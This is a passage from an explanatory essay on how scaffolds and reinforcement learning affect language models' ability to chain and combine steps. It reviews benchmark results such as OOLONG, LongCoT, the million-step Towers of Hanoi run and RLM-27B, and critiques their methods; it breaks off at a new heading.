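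The team used four tests. The tasks in OOLONG are much like this one. The questions in OOLONG-Pairs are about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. CodeQA has questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over several documents in a set of 1,000. The table gives scores for GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini handling the recursive scaffold's sub-calls.

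| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls, input in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode (a coding agent), input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive scaffold, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive scaffold, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
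| Recursive scaffold, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The scores for BrowseComp-Plus are zeros because its inputs, at 6 to 11 million tokens, don't fit in GPT-5's context window. On that test and on CodeQA, nearly all the improvement came from keeping the input out of the prompt, and an ordinary coding agent that could open a file did as well as the recursive scaffold. Sub-calls mattered on the other two tests, where a model has to judge the meaning of almost every line. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, found the same difference between tasks when they trained a smaller model inside several scaffolds. Code was enough for tasks such as tracing routes through a network, but OOLONG needed sub-calls.

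The rise from 0.1 to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs is striking because the 32,000-token input fits easily in GPT-5's context window, so the model failed even though it could read all of the input. However, the test has only 20 questions, and the scaffold's inventors adapted it from OOLONG themselves.

Deeper recursion didn't help every model. With Qwen3-Coder, allowing a second level of sub-calls lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5 did, and each extra level added more programs that could fail.

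### What people expected in 2023

AutoGPT appeared in the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4. It ran a model in a simple loop to pursue whatever goal the user typed in. That April, Beren Millidge argued in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (2023) that programs of this kind were a new type of general-purpose computer. In his analogy, the model is the processor, the context window is the working memory, an external database is the disk, and the scaffold is the program. Computers became much more useful as people wrote better software, and the analogy suggested that language models might do the same as people wrote better scaffolds.

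Others were at least as confident. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, another early essay, took for granted that scaffolds would make models more capable and left open only how much and how easily. *Scaffolded LLMs less obvious concerns* assumed, for the sake of discussion, that scaffolded models were a likely path to artificial general intelligence.

They were right about the loop. Guo and colleagues list Claude Code, Codex and Devin among the agents that can find and fix bugs across a whole codebase, and the loop Bolin describes is barely more complex than those people wrote in 2023. The models inside the loop have changed far more. GPT-4's context window held about 8,000 tokens when Millidge wrote, less than a hundredth of the largest windows now, and developers have since begun to train models to use tools.

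The hope that clever programs could make up for a weak model has fared worse. Alex Zhang, lead author of the work on recursive language models, acknowledges this in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026). He writes that for years most of the field expected larger networks to make any scaffold obsolete, which he calls a good bet for its time. He now expects the opposite, because he thinks models have become good enough to make scaffolds worthwhile.

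Millidge himself had identified unreliability as the main obstacle to chaining model calls. Programmers can chain millions of processor instructions because each one almost never fails, but calls to a language model fail far more often. He expected long chains of calls to need more reliable models and heavy error correction.

### How errors compound

If errors are independent and nothing fixes them, as in the earlier ten-step example, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

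Voting can supply the extra accuracy. If a program samples three answers at each step and takes the majority, the step fails only when at least two are wrong:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

Accuracy per step rises to 99.97%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%, for three times as many calls.

The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent. If a model always gets the same step wrong and the other 99 right, its average accuracy is still 99%, but it never completes the task, and no amount of voting helps. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike suggests that voting will correct fewer errors than the formula predicts.

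The formula also ignores that many mistakes can be undone, so it underestimates the chance of success. A coding agent can run the tests, see a failure and try again. If a check catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work, and the model can retry, the chance of completing 100 steps at 99% accuracy per step is about 90%, even without voting. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether such a check is available.

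### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) apply the arithmetic to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 disks the team used. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but failed almost every time with more.

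The team made a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning, which made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves.

A majority vote of three would not have been enough. At 99.9% accuracy, it leaves about three errors per million moves, so only 4% of runs would finish without one. Meyerson and colleagues instead kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

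$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If a single call picks the right move 99.9% of the time and the winning move must lead by three votes, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion per move, and 99.9% of million-move runs should succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes on each move. A move usually takes three calls, and the full puzzle takes a little over three million. The program solved the full puzzle without an error.

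Some errors were not independent. The researchers expected the first two answers to both be wrong on at most one or two moves, but this happened on many more. These errors often occurred in very long or badly formatted answers, so the program discarded such answers and sampled again. Even then, one move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model repeatedly read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. If it had made that mistake 60% of the time, the right answer would have had only a 23% chance of winning the vote, and a single wrong move would have ruined the run.

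Every prompt included the method for solving the puzzle, so the model didn't have to work it out. The model was told to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move hadn't involved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. This rule solves the puzzle when the number of disks is even, and a dozen lines of ordinary code can follow it. The researchers also decided what counted as a step and what information each call needed. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can carry out known operations reliably. It didn't test whether a model can work out which operations to combine, which is also part of general reasoning.

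Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight from execution and say they chose to study execution. They also report that models usually suggest the same rule when not given one, so a model could probably have supplied the method for this famous puzzle. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, they had the model split each problem into two simpler ones, vote on the split and repeat the process up to five levels deep. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. Here the model chose how to split the problems, though anyone who has learned long multiplication knows roughly how to do that.

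### LongCoT, with and without tips

The questions in LongCoT, a benchmark that Motwani and colleagues released in 2026, are hard partly because of their structure. Each question links several sub-problems, and the answer to one may be an input to two others. Models can often solve the sub-problems separately but fail on the full question. On LongCoT-mini, an easier version with about 500 questions, GPT-5.2 did best of the models the team tested, solving 38.7%.

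The team had also tried a recursive scaffold, which usually made results worse. They concluded that such scaffolds can split up a long text but struggle to track a web of dependencies. Zhang and Khattab doubted this in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, because code can describe a web of dependencies as easily as a list. They ran their own scaffold with GPT-5.2.

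| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With recursive scaffold | With scaffold and tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The scaffold raised the overall score by 12 points, but the maths score fell to about a fifth of the model's score without it. Raymond Weitekamp ran a different implementation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and saw a similar pattern, with 85% in chess and 6.3% in maths.

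Zhang and Khattab read the records of the runs to find out why. Most failures were time-outs. The model had tried to solve a maths or computer-science sub-problem by brute force, which crashed the Python session and ended the attempt. At other times it split the question sensibly and gave the parts to sub-agents, but it rarely checked their answers. Zhang and Khattab then asked Claude Code to read the records and write tips for avoiding these mistakes. The resulting prompt explained how LongCoT questions fit together, worked through an invented example and warned against brute force. With the same tips in every subject, the overall score rose to 65.6%.

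GPT-5.2 scored 5.6% in maths with the scaffold but 26.0% without it, so the lower score evidently greatly understated its ability. The tips mostly reversed the harm done by the scaffold. With both the scaffold and the tips, the model scored 6.0 points higher in maths and 5.6 points higher in computer science than it did alone. With roughly 100 questions per subject, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

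About 80% of the final gain over the plain model came from logic and chess, where a short program can search through the possibilities. The plain model could not run one, and Motwani's team had already warned that access to code inflates a scaffold's scores in those two subjects. In the other three subjects, the model averaged 34.5% alone, 22.2% with the scaffold, and 43.3% with the scaffold and tips.

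The 65.6% is also not a fair forecast for new questions, because Claude Code wrote the tips after reading attempts at LongCoT-mini, and Zhang and Khattab then tested them on the same questions. The tips contained general advice rather than answers, so the advantage from this overlap may be modest, but measuring it would require a test on fresh questions. The full benchmark has 2,500 questions with the same structure and would be a natural place to start.

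Zhang and Khattab ran one useful control. They had Claude Code write similar tips for GPT-5.2 without the scaffold and spent more time refining them, but GPT-5.2 generally did worse with the tips than without them. Tips on how to split a question don't seem to help much if the model must keep track of all the parts in one long chain of thought. A better comparison would give the model a Python session and the tips but no sub-calls, to separate the benefit of recursion from the benefit of running code.

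### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

The experiment takes its name from *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, in which Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) claim that people badly underuse existing models and that the next leap in capability will come from models that manage their own calls rather than from larger networks.

One argument for chaining model calls starts from the fact that models do well on inputs like those they trained on but become unreliable on inputs that are much longer or stranger. A strange task may still consist of ordinary parts. For example, nobody trains a model to compare every pair of entries in one particular list of thousands, but comparing two entries is easy. If a program gives every call a familiar input, the whole system can solve a task that no single call could. But the model must also be able to find a way to split up the task, so splitting it has to be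 a familiar kind of problem too.

Zhang, Li and Khattab write that most scaffolds contain their designers' intuitions about one kind of task, and that these tend to break when the model or the task changes. A failure inside such a scaffold may therefore be due more to the scaffold than to the model. The maths result on LongCoT is an example, since anyone who saw only the 5.6% score would have badly misjudged GPT-5.2.

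Whoever writes the scaffold does part of the reasoning, so the model doesn't deserve all the credit when the scaffold succeeds. On the Towers of Hanoi, the researchers' prompt contained the whole solution method. In tree search on the Game of 24, Yao's team decided what counted as a partial solution and when to drop one. With ReAct, the examples in the prompt seem to have supplied much of the plan. The tips for LongCoT described the structure of the actual test questions. If splitting a problem well is the hard part, someone who writes the split into the scaffold has already done that part for the model.

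Zhang and Khattab answer that a model wrote the tips. If Claude Code can work out what GPT-5.2 should do differently, they argue, current models must already have the knowledge, and no human insight is needed. This argument is fair but incomplete, because a person still read the records, diagnosed the failures and decided that tips were the remedy. Claude Code also had many failed attempts at the same kind of question to learn from, and someone with a single unfamiliar problem has none. Even then, some evidence would be available. An agent could see that a program had crashed without an answer key, and use that to correct itself partway through.

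The long-input tests are better evidence for the hypothesis, because the scaffold's instructions there are general and GPT-5 wrote its own code for splitting the input. But the instructions still made a difference. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that GPT-5 scored much better on OOLONG when the prompt included worked examples, even examples unrelated to the task. The splits were also simple, and mostly involved cutting a list into pieces and treating each piece the same way. These tests don't show that a model can find the right lemma for a proof, which is a different sort of problem.

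According to *Recursive Language Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides with the same title as the paper, any problem that a computer can solve has a recursive decomposition, and using it can shrink the required context exponentially. Like the theorems about chains of thought, this result guarantees that a good method exists, but not that a model will find it.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on bad management. It would be easier to test if they published a scaffold and its prompt, then ran them unchanged on kinds of problem that nobody had used to tune either. Most of the direct evidence so far comes from the group that invented recursive language models, so an independent test would help.

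Zhang, Li and Khattab think current models can already produce the right decompositions but do so too rarely, and they expect training to make them common. So even on their view, a better program around the model isn't enough without training. Reinforcement learning on single answers relies on the same assumption, that the model already has the ability but rarely shows it.

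## Training models to combine skills they already have

A model may be able to do every part of a task and still almost never complete the whole. Training could then make it complete the task regularly without teaching it any new part. This is the best case for the view that reinforcement learning builds abilities, because supporters only have to show that the trained model regularly does something the base model wouldn't have done in any reasonable number of attempts, not that a reward puts knowledge into the network. That depends on whether a model can learn to combine the parts it can already do, and experiments on this question have produced surprisingly different results.

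### How better parts can make a new whole

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, apply the arithmetic of compounding errors to a five-step problem. Suppose that the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the success rate on the whole problem changes like this:

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.7^5 \approx 0.168$$

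The model becomes 2.3 times as likely to get each step right and 69 times as likely to solve the whole problem, going from about one success in 400 attempts to about one in six.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends, as before, on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate compatible with 128 failures in a row, and as within reach at 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. By these thresholds, training brings the five-step problem within reach. But the base model, with a success rate of 0.24%, has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024.

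The same arithmetic explains why practising the parts can work better than practising the whole. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With 16 attempts per question, only 4% of groups on the five-step problem would contain a success, whereas 99.7% of groups on a single step would contain both successes and failures. The rescaling rule for the ideal result of training supports this too. With β at 0.5, a reward of 1 for correct answers multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4. Rewarding only the whole answer would raise its success rate from 0.24% to 1.8%. Rewarding each step separately would raise every step from 30% to 76%, and the whole from 0.24% to 25%. (Five rewards also let the model move further from its starting point in total, so part of that advantage comes from a looser limit.)

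However, the formula leaves out how the model gets from one step to the next. A model practising a single step starts from a clearly stated question, but in a chain it has to start the fourth step from whatever it wrote for the third, and it must also work out that the fourth step comes next. If it is bad at working out what comes next, getting better at the individual steps won't help much.

### Practising one step at a time

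Wang and colleagues tested the argument with four systems of calculation that models were unlikely to know from pretraining. In one, each state is three letters, and two states are combined by adding their letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The others used coded moves along a line, knitting instructions that could cancel each other out, and turns of a Rubik's Cube. The team trained six models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five operations in a row.

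Training raised the success rate above the 12.5% threshold on 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. The trained models solved the problems that passed this threshold about 60% of the time on average. The product of the success rates on individual steps also predicted the success rate on the full problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

This is good evidence that practising the parts can sometimes be enough. But more than three-quarters of the unsolved problems stayed below the threshold. Rewards on the single-operation problems also started near zero, and the team accepted only exact matches in an unfamiliar notation, so some of the improvement may come from models learning to write answers in that notation. Within each system, the models mostly had to repeat one kind of operation, so it was easy to know what came next.

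Training made the Llama and Gemma models much better at their weak operations but worse at some of their strong ones. The Qwen models got only slightly worse at their strong operations. GRPO maximises average reward, so a gain on many problems can outweigh a loss on a few. Getting worse at one operation also lowers success on longer problems that use it. If the operation's success rate falls from 95% to 80%, every chain that uses it once becomes 16% less likely to succeed.

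### A model that had never mixed two operations

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, got a much more discouraging result. They trained small networks of 45 million parameters from scratch, which let them control all of the networks' training data. The networks applied two operations to short strings. "Traversal" replaces each character with its partner in a fixed table, so TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT. "Shift" moves the first character to the end, so TSKE3 becomes SKE3T.

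In pretraining, the networks saw two traversals in a row or two shifts in a row, but never a traversal with a shift. They scored 0% on problems that mixed the two, and GRPO didn't raise the score, even when the team rewarded success on those problems. When mixed problems made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, the score reached 75%. GRPO could then add up to 10 points, depending on the order of the operations and the amount of mixed data.

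Ni and colleagues explain this with the rescaling rule, which can't raise a probability from zero. Their formulas also imply that training helps most when the model's initial success rate is neither very low nor very high. With β at 0.5, the largest gain is on a problem that the model solves 27% of the time before training and 73% after. Their experiments broadly fit this, as the networks improved little or not at all on problems they had never solved or had nearly always solved.

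Like the formula for RLHF, their proof ignores any carry-over from one problem to another, although Wang and colleagues observed such carry-over. A score of 0% also doesn't prove that a network lacks a skill. In one of Ni's own results, networks pretrained only on two-step and three-step traversals scored 0% on one-step traversals, but training them with GRPO on one-step problems raised their score by about 6 points. The longer problems contain the single step, so the networks probably had the skill but almost never stopped after one step.

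These networks had four layers, and their training data never included two different operations in a row. Commercial models are trained on many recipes, proofs and computer programs in which one kind of step follows another. Ni's experiment shows that a network can learn two skills without learning to combine them, but it is weak evidence that large models have this problem.

### Rewarding the combination itself

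Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, worked with functions that change strings of text. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter. Then f(g("cat")) is f("catt"), or "ttac". A model that knows both functions still has to apply g first, although f is written first, and pass the result to f. The researchers found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to nest such functions, and concluded that training on problems that require composition matters for learning new skills.

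*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, from September 2026, compares the two kinds of training more directly. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. They trained another copy on sequences of operations, which might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained both copies for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10, then tested them on lengths up to 30.

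Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences of them. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences a lot, and it usually worked about as well for single operations as training on them directly. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test of mixed insertions and deletions with two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

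The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merge, where the model has to retrieve results it wrote much earlier. Even before training, the model did the single operations in these tasks almost perfectly. At 99% accuracy per step, it would have completed 30 steps correctly 74% of the time. Yet the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero as the tasks got longer, so the difficulty was evidently in combining the operations. The copy trained on whole tasks did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply with length.

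The comparison slightly favours training on sequences, because a sequence of five to ten operations gives more practice than a single operation for the same number of training steps. But the extra practice can't explain the result for branching tasks, where the model had almost nothing left to learn about single operations.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied the idea to ordinary mathematics. One of their problems asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The sum is 7, and they call it X. They take a second problem, replace the number 1 in it with Y, and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." The model has to solve the first problem to solve the second, but the program checks only the final answer.

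They trained four Qwen3 base models on these two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. The table compares these models with ones trained on the original problems. The last two columns give the success rate per part that would produce each score if the three parts were independent and equally hard.

| Model | Score after ordinary training | Score after two-part training | Implied rate per part, ordinary | Implied rate per part, two-part |
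|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3 | 69.4 | 74 | 89 |
| 8B | 46.4 | 73.7 | 77 | 90 |
| 14B | 70.1 | 80.4 | 89 | 93 |
| 30B-A3B | 58.5 | 78.4 | 84 | 92 |

An improvement of only 15 points per part would therefore account for the 4B model's gain of 29 points. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the format, since only the models with two-part training had practised on sentences like "Y is 6 less than X". Gains on ordinary tests were smaller. With the same number of training problems, the 4B model's average over six tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 28.1 to 30.3. The 30B-A3B model gained 11.5 points, but it had a lot of room to improve because it had scored well below the 14B model after ordinary training.

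Control experiments make the study more convincing than its headline figure alone. When Xu and colleagues put two unrelated problems in one prompt, the 4B model's average fell to 24.8. When they linked the problems but supplied the first answer, it stayed at 28.0. The benefit seems to depend on the model having to find a result and then use it. Linking the problems also makes the final answer a stricter test of the working, because a wrong first answer nearly always leads to a wrong final one. Only 0.43% of the responses they analysed reached the right final answer after a wrong intermediate value.

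The last control concerned difficulty. Within 50 steps of ordinary training, the 4B model was solving more than half of its 12,000 problems on every attempt, and that share later settled at around 75%. The model learns nothing from those problems under GRPO either, since every attempt gets the same score. Linking two easy problems makes a harder one, so any source of harder problems might have helped. To test whether a model could still learn from the easy problems, the team took 7,200 that a partly trained model always solved. Sampling up to 32 attempts at each to find a mistake raised the model's average by only 0.4 points, while linking the problems raised it by 2.7.

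### Shapes that stay hard

The chains in these experiments mostly run in one direction. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked at the shape of the combination as well as its length. They used Countdown, a generalised Game of 24 in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach any given target. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers.

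The models also improved on bigger puzzles. Within 32 attempts, the 7B model solved 98% of the four-number puzzles, 75% of the five-number puzzles and 45% of the six-number puzzles. In a separate run, the team removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from the training data, including the four-number versions. The trained 1.5B model still learned to use the pattern. The base model could already write such expressions, but it rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Training therefore seems to have taught the model when to use the pattern.

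Park and colleagues had to build their own puzzles to see this clearly. Common Countdown generators mostly produce sums and differences, because a sum of four numbers can be written in 120 equivalent ways, while a pattern like A/(B − C/D) can be written in only one. A model could score well on puzzles from these generators while failing nearly all the ones that need planning.

If the numbers are 3, 3, 8 and 8 and the target is 24, the solution is 8/(3 − 8/3), since 3 − 8/3 is a third. Someone writing this from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before working out the divisor. The models usually found it hardest to get expressions right when most of the calculation was in the second half. The table shows how often a model's answer was correct when it used each shape of expression.

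| Shape of a four-number expression | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers, divided by one | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Two numbers, divided by two | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| One number, divided by three | 61 | 76 | 80 |
| Three numbers, minus one | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Two numbers, minus two | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| One number, minus three | 73 | 76 | 86 |

The need to plan ahead may be a barrier mainly for small models, rather than the fundamental one Park and colleagues describe. For division, the gap between "one number, divided by three" and its mirror image shrinks from 16 points in the smallest model to 3 in the largest. For subtraction, the 7B model does slightly better on the shape expected to be harder. These are only three models from one family, too few to establish a trend.

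They also looked for the effect in formal proofs, using Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained to write proofs that a computer can check. Among proofs that split into two sub-proofs, 35% of those in the model's example data had most of the work in the second, compared with 29% of those the model wrote for the same statements after reinforcement learning. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the version of the model from just before reinforcement learning wasn't available and they had to assume that it would have written proofs like those in the example data.

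### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less once we separate what the models had met in pretraining from what the training problems asked of them.

| Study | Earlier exposure to combining | Training problems | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | None | Single or mixed operations | Stayed at 0% |
| Ni and colleagues | 2.5% of pretraining | Single or mixed operations | Up to 10 points added |
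| Wang and colleagues | Broad pretraining | Single operations | 22.6% of unsolved problems came within reach |
| *Compositional Reasoning* | Broad pretraining | Single operations | Little gain |
| *Compositional Reasoning* | Broad pretraining | Sequences and branching tasks | Large gain, shrinking with length |
| Park and colleagues | Broad pretraining | Small puzzles | Gains on larger puzzles and new patterns |
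| Xu and colleagues | Broad pretraining | Two-part problems | Large gain on three-part problems |

Pretraining has to leave the model with some chance of combining skills. Ni's networks had none until the team added a little mixed data. In all the other studies, the models had been pretrained on enough ordinary text to combine two steps at least occasionally.

The conflict between Wang's results and those of *Compositional Reasoning* is harder to explain, because both teams trained ordinary pretrained models on single operations. The most likely reason is that the models had different weaknesses. Wang's models started out very poor at the invented operations, but chaining them only required carrying forward a running result, which any model has seen in thousands of arithmetic examples, so training on single operations removed the main obstacle. In the branching tasks, the models could already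 do the steps but had trouble keeping track of them, which practice on single steps could not teach. This is a conjecture, since nobody has run both sets of tasks on the same model. It would be fairly easy to test by measuring, before training, how often a model gets a step right on its own and how often it gets the same step right in the middle of a chain.

If the explanation holds, developers can't assume that a model will combine skills it learned separately, so the training problems have to include some that require combining them. They don't have to include every combination, or even the longest ones. Training on two-part problems also improved results on three-part problems, and training on problems with four numbers improved results on problems with six. So far, though, this generalisation mostly extends to problems that look like slightly bigger versions of the training problems.

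### Training a model inside its scaffold

In the experiments above, the model had to complete every step of the chain in one response. A scaffold can take over much of that work, and developers can train the model to use it. In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab reported training a model to use the recursive scaffold, in which the model writes code to split a long input and call a model on the pieces.

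They start from the idea behind the "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis, that an unfamiliar task can consist of familiar parts. They call a run "locally in-distribution" if every call in it gets a familiar input, even when the task as a whole is new. An ordinary agent's prompt can grow longer and stranger than anything in its training, whereas the main model in the recursive scaffold receives very little of the input. Suppose this model has learned to label 1,000 questions by splitting them among 20 sub-calls of 50 questions each. Labeling 8,000 questions takes 160 sub-calls, but the main model doesn't have to learn anything new, because the code is the same and each sub-call still gets 50 questions.

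To test this, the team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training inputs had up to 64,000 tokens and two relevant items, while the test inputs had 2 to 4 million tokens and eight relevant items. The team trained the model separately in four setups: with no scaffold, in a coding agent called Pi, in a scaffold that could run code but not make sub-calls, and in the recursive scaffold.

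Without a scaffold, the model often earned higher rewards on the short tasks, but much of the gain disappeared on the long ones. In the recursive scaffold, it learned more slowly, but its results on long tasks closely followed its results on short ones. In the Pi scaffold, on tasks that required judging the meaning of every entry, the model learned habits that worked on short inputs but failed on long ones, such as reading a fixed set of passages or writing out long lists by hand.

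The comparison with the plain model is a little unfair for the longest inputs. When an input didn't fit in the model's context window, the team extended the window with a standard technique, so the test measured both what the model had learned and how well that technique worked.

Some of the training also carried over to new subjects. A model that had learned to sort general questions by type could sort messages into spam and not spam, in inputs four times as long. One that had learned to find documents written in a similar style could find mathematics problems with similar solutions. The recursive scaffold did best on all three such transfers the team tried. The main model had learned a routine for splitting up the work, and the sub-calls handled the subject matter. But the team had picked each pair of tasks because the same routine would solve both.

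### RLM-27B

The team then tested the models on eight harder benchmarks structured differently from the short training tasks. The table gives average scores for the 30B model and for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and stronger model.

| Version | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a scaffold | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| In the recursive scaffold, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
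| After reinforcement learning on purpose-built tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM-27B | – | 58.5 |

Training on the short tasks added 7 points for the weaker model, which only brought it back to its score without a scaffold. It added 2.4 points for the stronger model. The gains mostly did not transfer to new tasks that needed a different way of splitting the work, although the individual calls were familiar, which had suggested broad transfer.

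Zhang and colleagues responded by building custom training tasks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 examples from a separate portion of each benchmark, along with records of the base model's attempts. Opus worked out a program that should solve that type of task, then created easier artificial tasks that had different content but could be solved with the same program. Some of these tasks used fake sub-calls that returned prepared answers, which made training much cheaper. A model in the recursive scaffold worked on the artificial tasks with the program as a hint, and the team kept the good attempts. They then produced RLM-27B by training Qwen3.8-27B to imitate about 8,000 records of the main model's work and 1,500 records of sub-calls.

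The team reports an average relative improvement of 26.9%, or 12.4 points, from 46.1 to 58.5. Three of the eight benchmarks account for 70% of the gain, and the score on BrowseComp-Plus barely changed. RLM-27B was also more efficient, using 6.5 rounds per task compared with the base model's 18.4. It made at least one sub-call on 97% of tasks, up from 43%.

RLM-27B learned by imitation, so its gains don't show how well training with a reward works. Reinforcement learning on the same artificial tasks, without hints, is a better test, and it gave a gain of 6.8 points. But Opus had designed those tasks around a split already known to work. Imitation gave a larger gain, which suggests that the model still struggled to find a good split without being shown one.

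The problem of joining tasks together appeared again in a further experiment. The team took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and strung them together in fours, so that the model had to solve each one to unlock the next. If the tasks were independent, it should have finished about 90% of the sets, but it finished 55.2%, even with two tries at each task. The 97.5% is probably slightly too high, because the team had selected tasks on which the model did well. But to explain the shortfall, the true rate would have to be as low as 86%, or lower still if the second tries are counted.

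By default, RLM-27B worked through all four tasks in one growing history. When the team told it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the scaffold, the rate fell to 47.2%. After training on examples of this handover, the rate rose to 77.5%. Training on the same examples roughly halved the rate for the base model, which wasn't reliable on the single tasks. So the model needed both reliability on the single tasks and practice at combining them, much as in the experiments without a scaffold.

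### Tasks that divide well

As in the earlier tests of the recursive scaffold, most of these tasks involve a long input that a program can cut into similar pieces. A model that has learned to write a loop over those pieces passes the longer test almost automatically, because the solution hardly changes. This is useful, and the plain model couldn't do it, but it makes the 64-fold increase in length less impressive than it sounds.

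The team also invented the recursive scaffold and OOLONG-Pairs, and members of the team helped create another of the benchmarks, OBLIQ-Bench. The team designed the artificial tasks with the eight target benchmarks in mind, so RLM-27B had already seen the types of question in the test, though not the questions themselves. The main comparison is also with untrained models in other scaffolds, so it can't show how much the same effort would have achieved with, say, a coding agent.

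Zhang and colleagues call a prompt "in-distribution" if the model can reasonably be expected to handle it, whether or not it trained on anything similar. Their explanation for success is partly circular if the evidence that a call is in-distribution is that the model answers it correctly. They offer one independent measure, the overlap in wording between the main model's work on long tasks and its successful work in training. The overlap was high in the scaffolds that kept the input out of the prompt, but it was also high for Pi, including on tasks where Pi did badly, so similar wording wasn't enough for success.

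RLM-27B needs the same kind of independent test as the "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis, on types of task that played no part in its training and have no obvious way to be split up. Comparing it with its base model in the same scaffold would show whether it has learned something about how to divide problems or only eight useful routines.

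## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 98.6% in another, at the same reasoning setting. Dividing the credit for the higher score between the model and the scaffold requires some knowledge of the tasks involved in the games, because a scaffold can help with only some of these tasks.

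### Games without instructions

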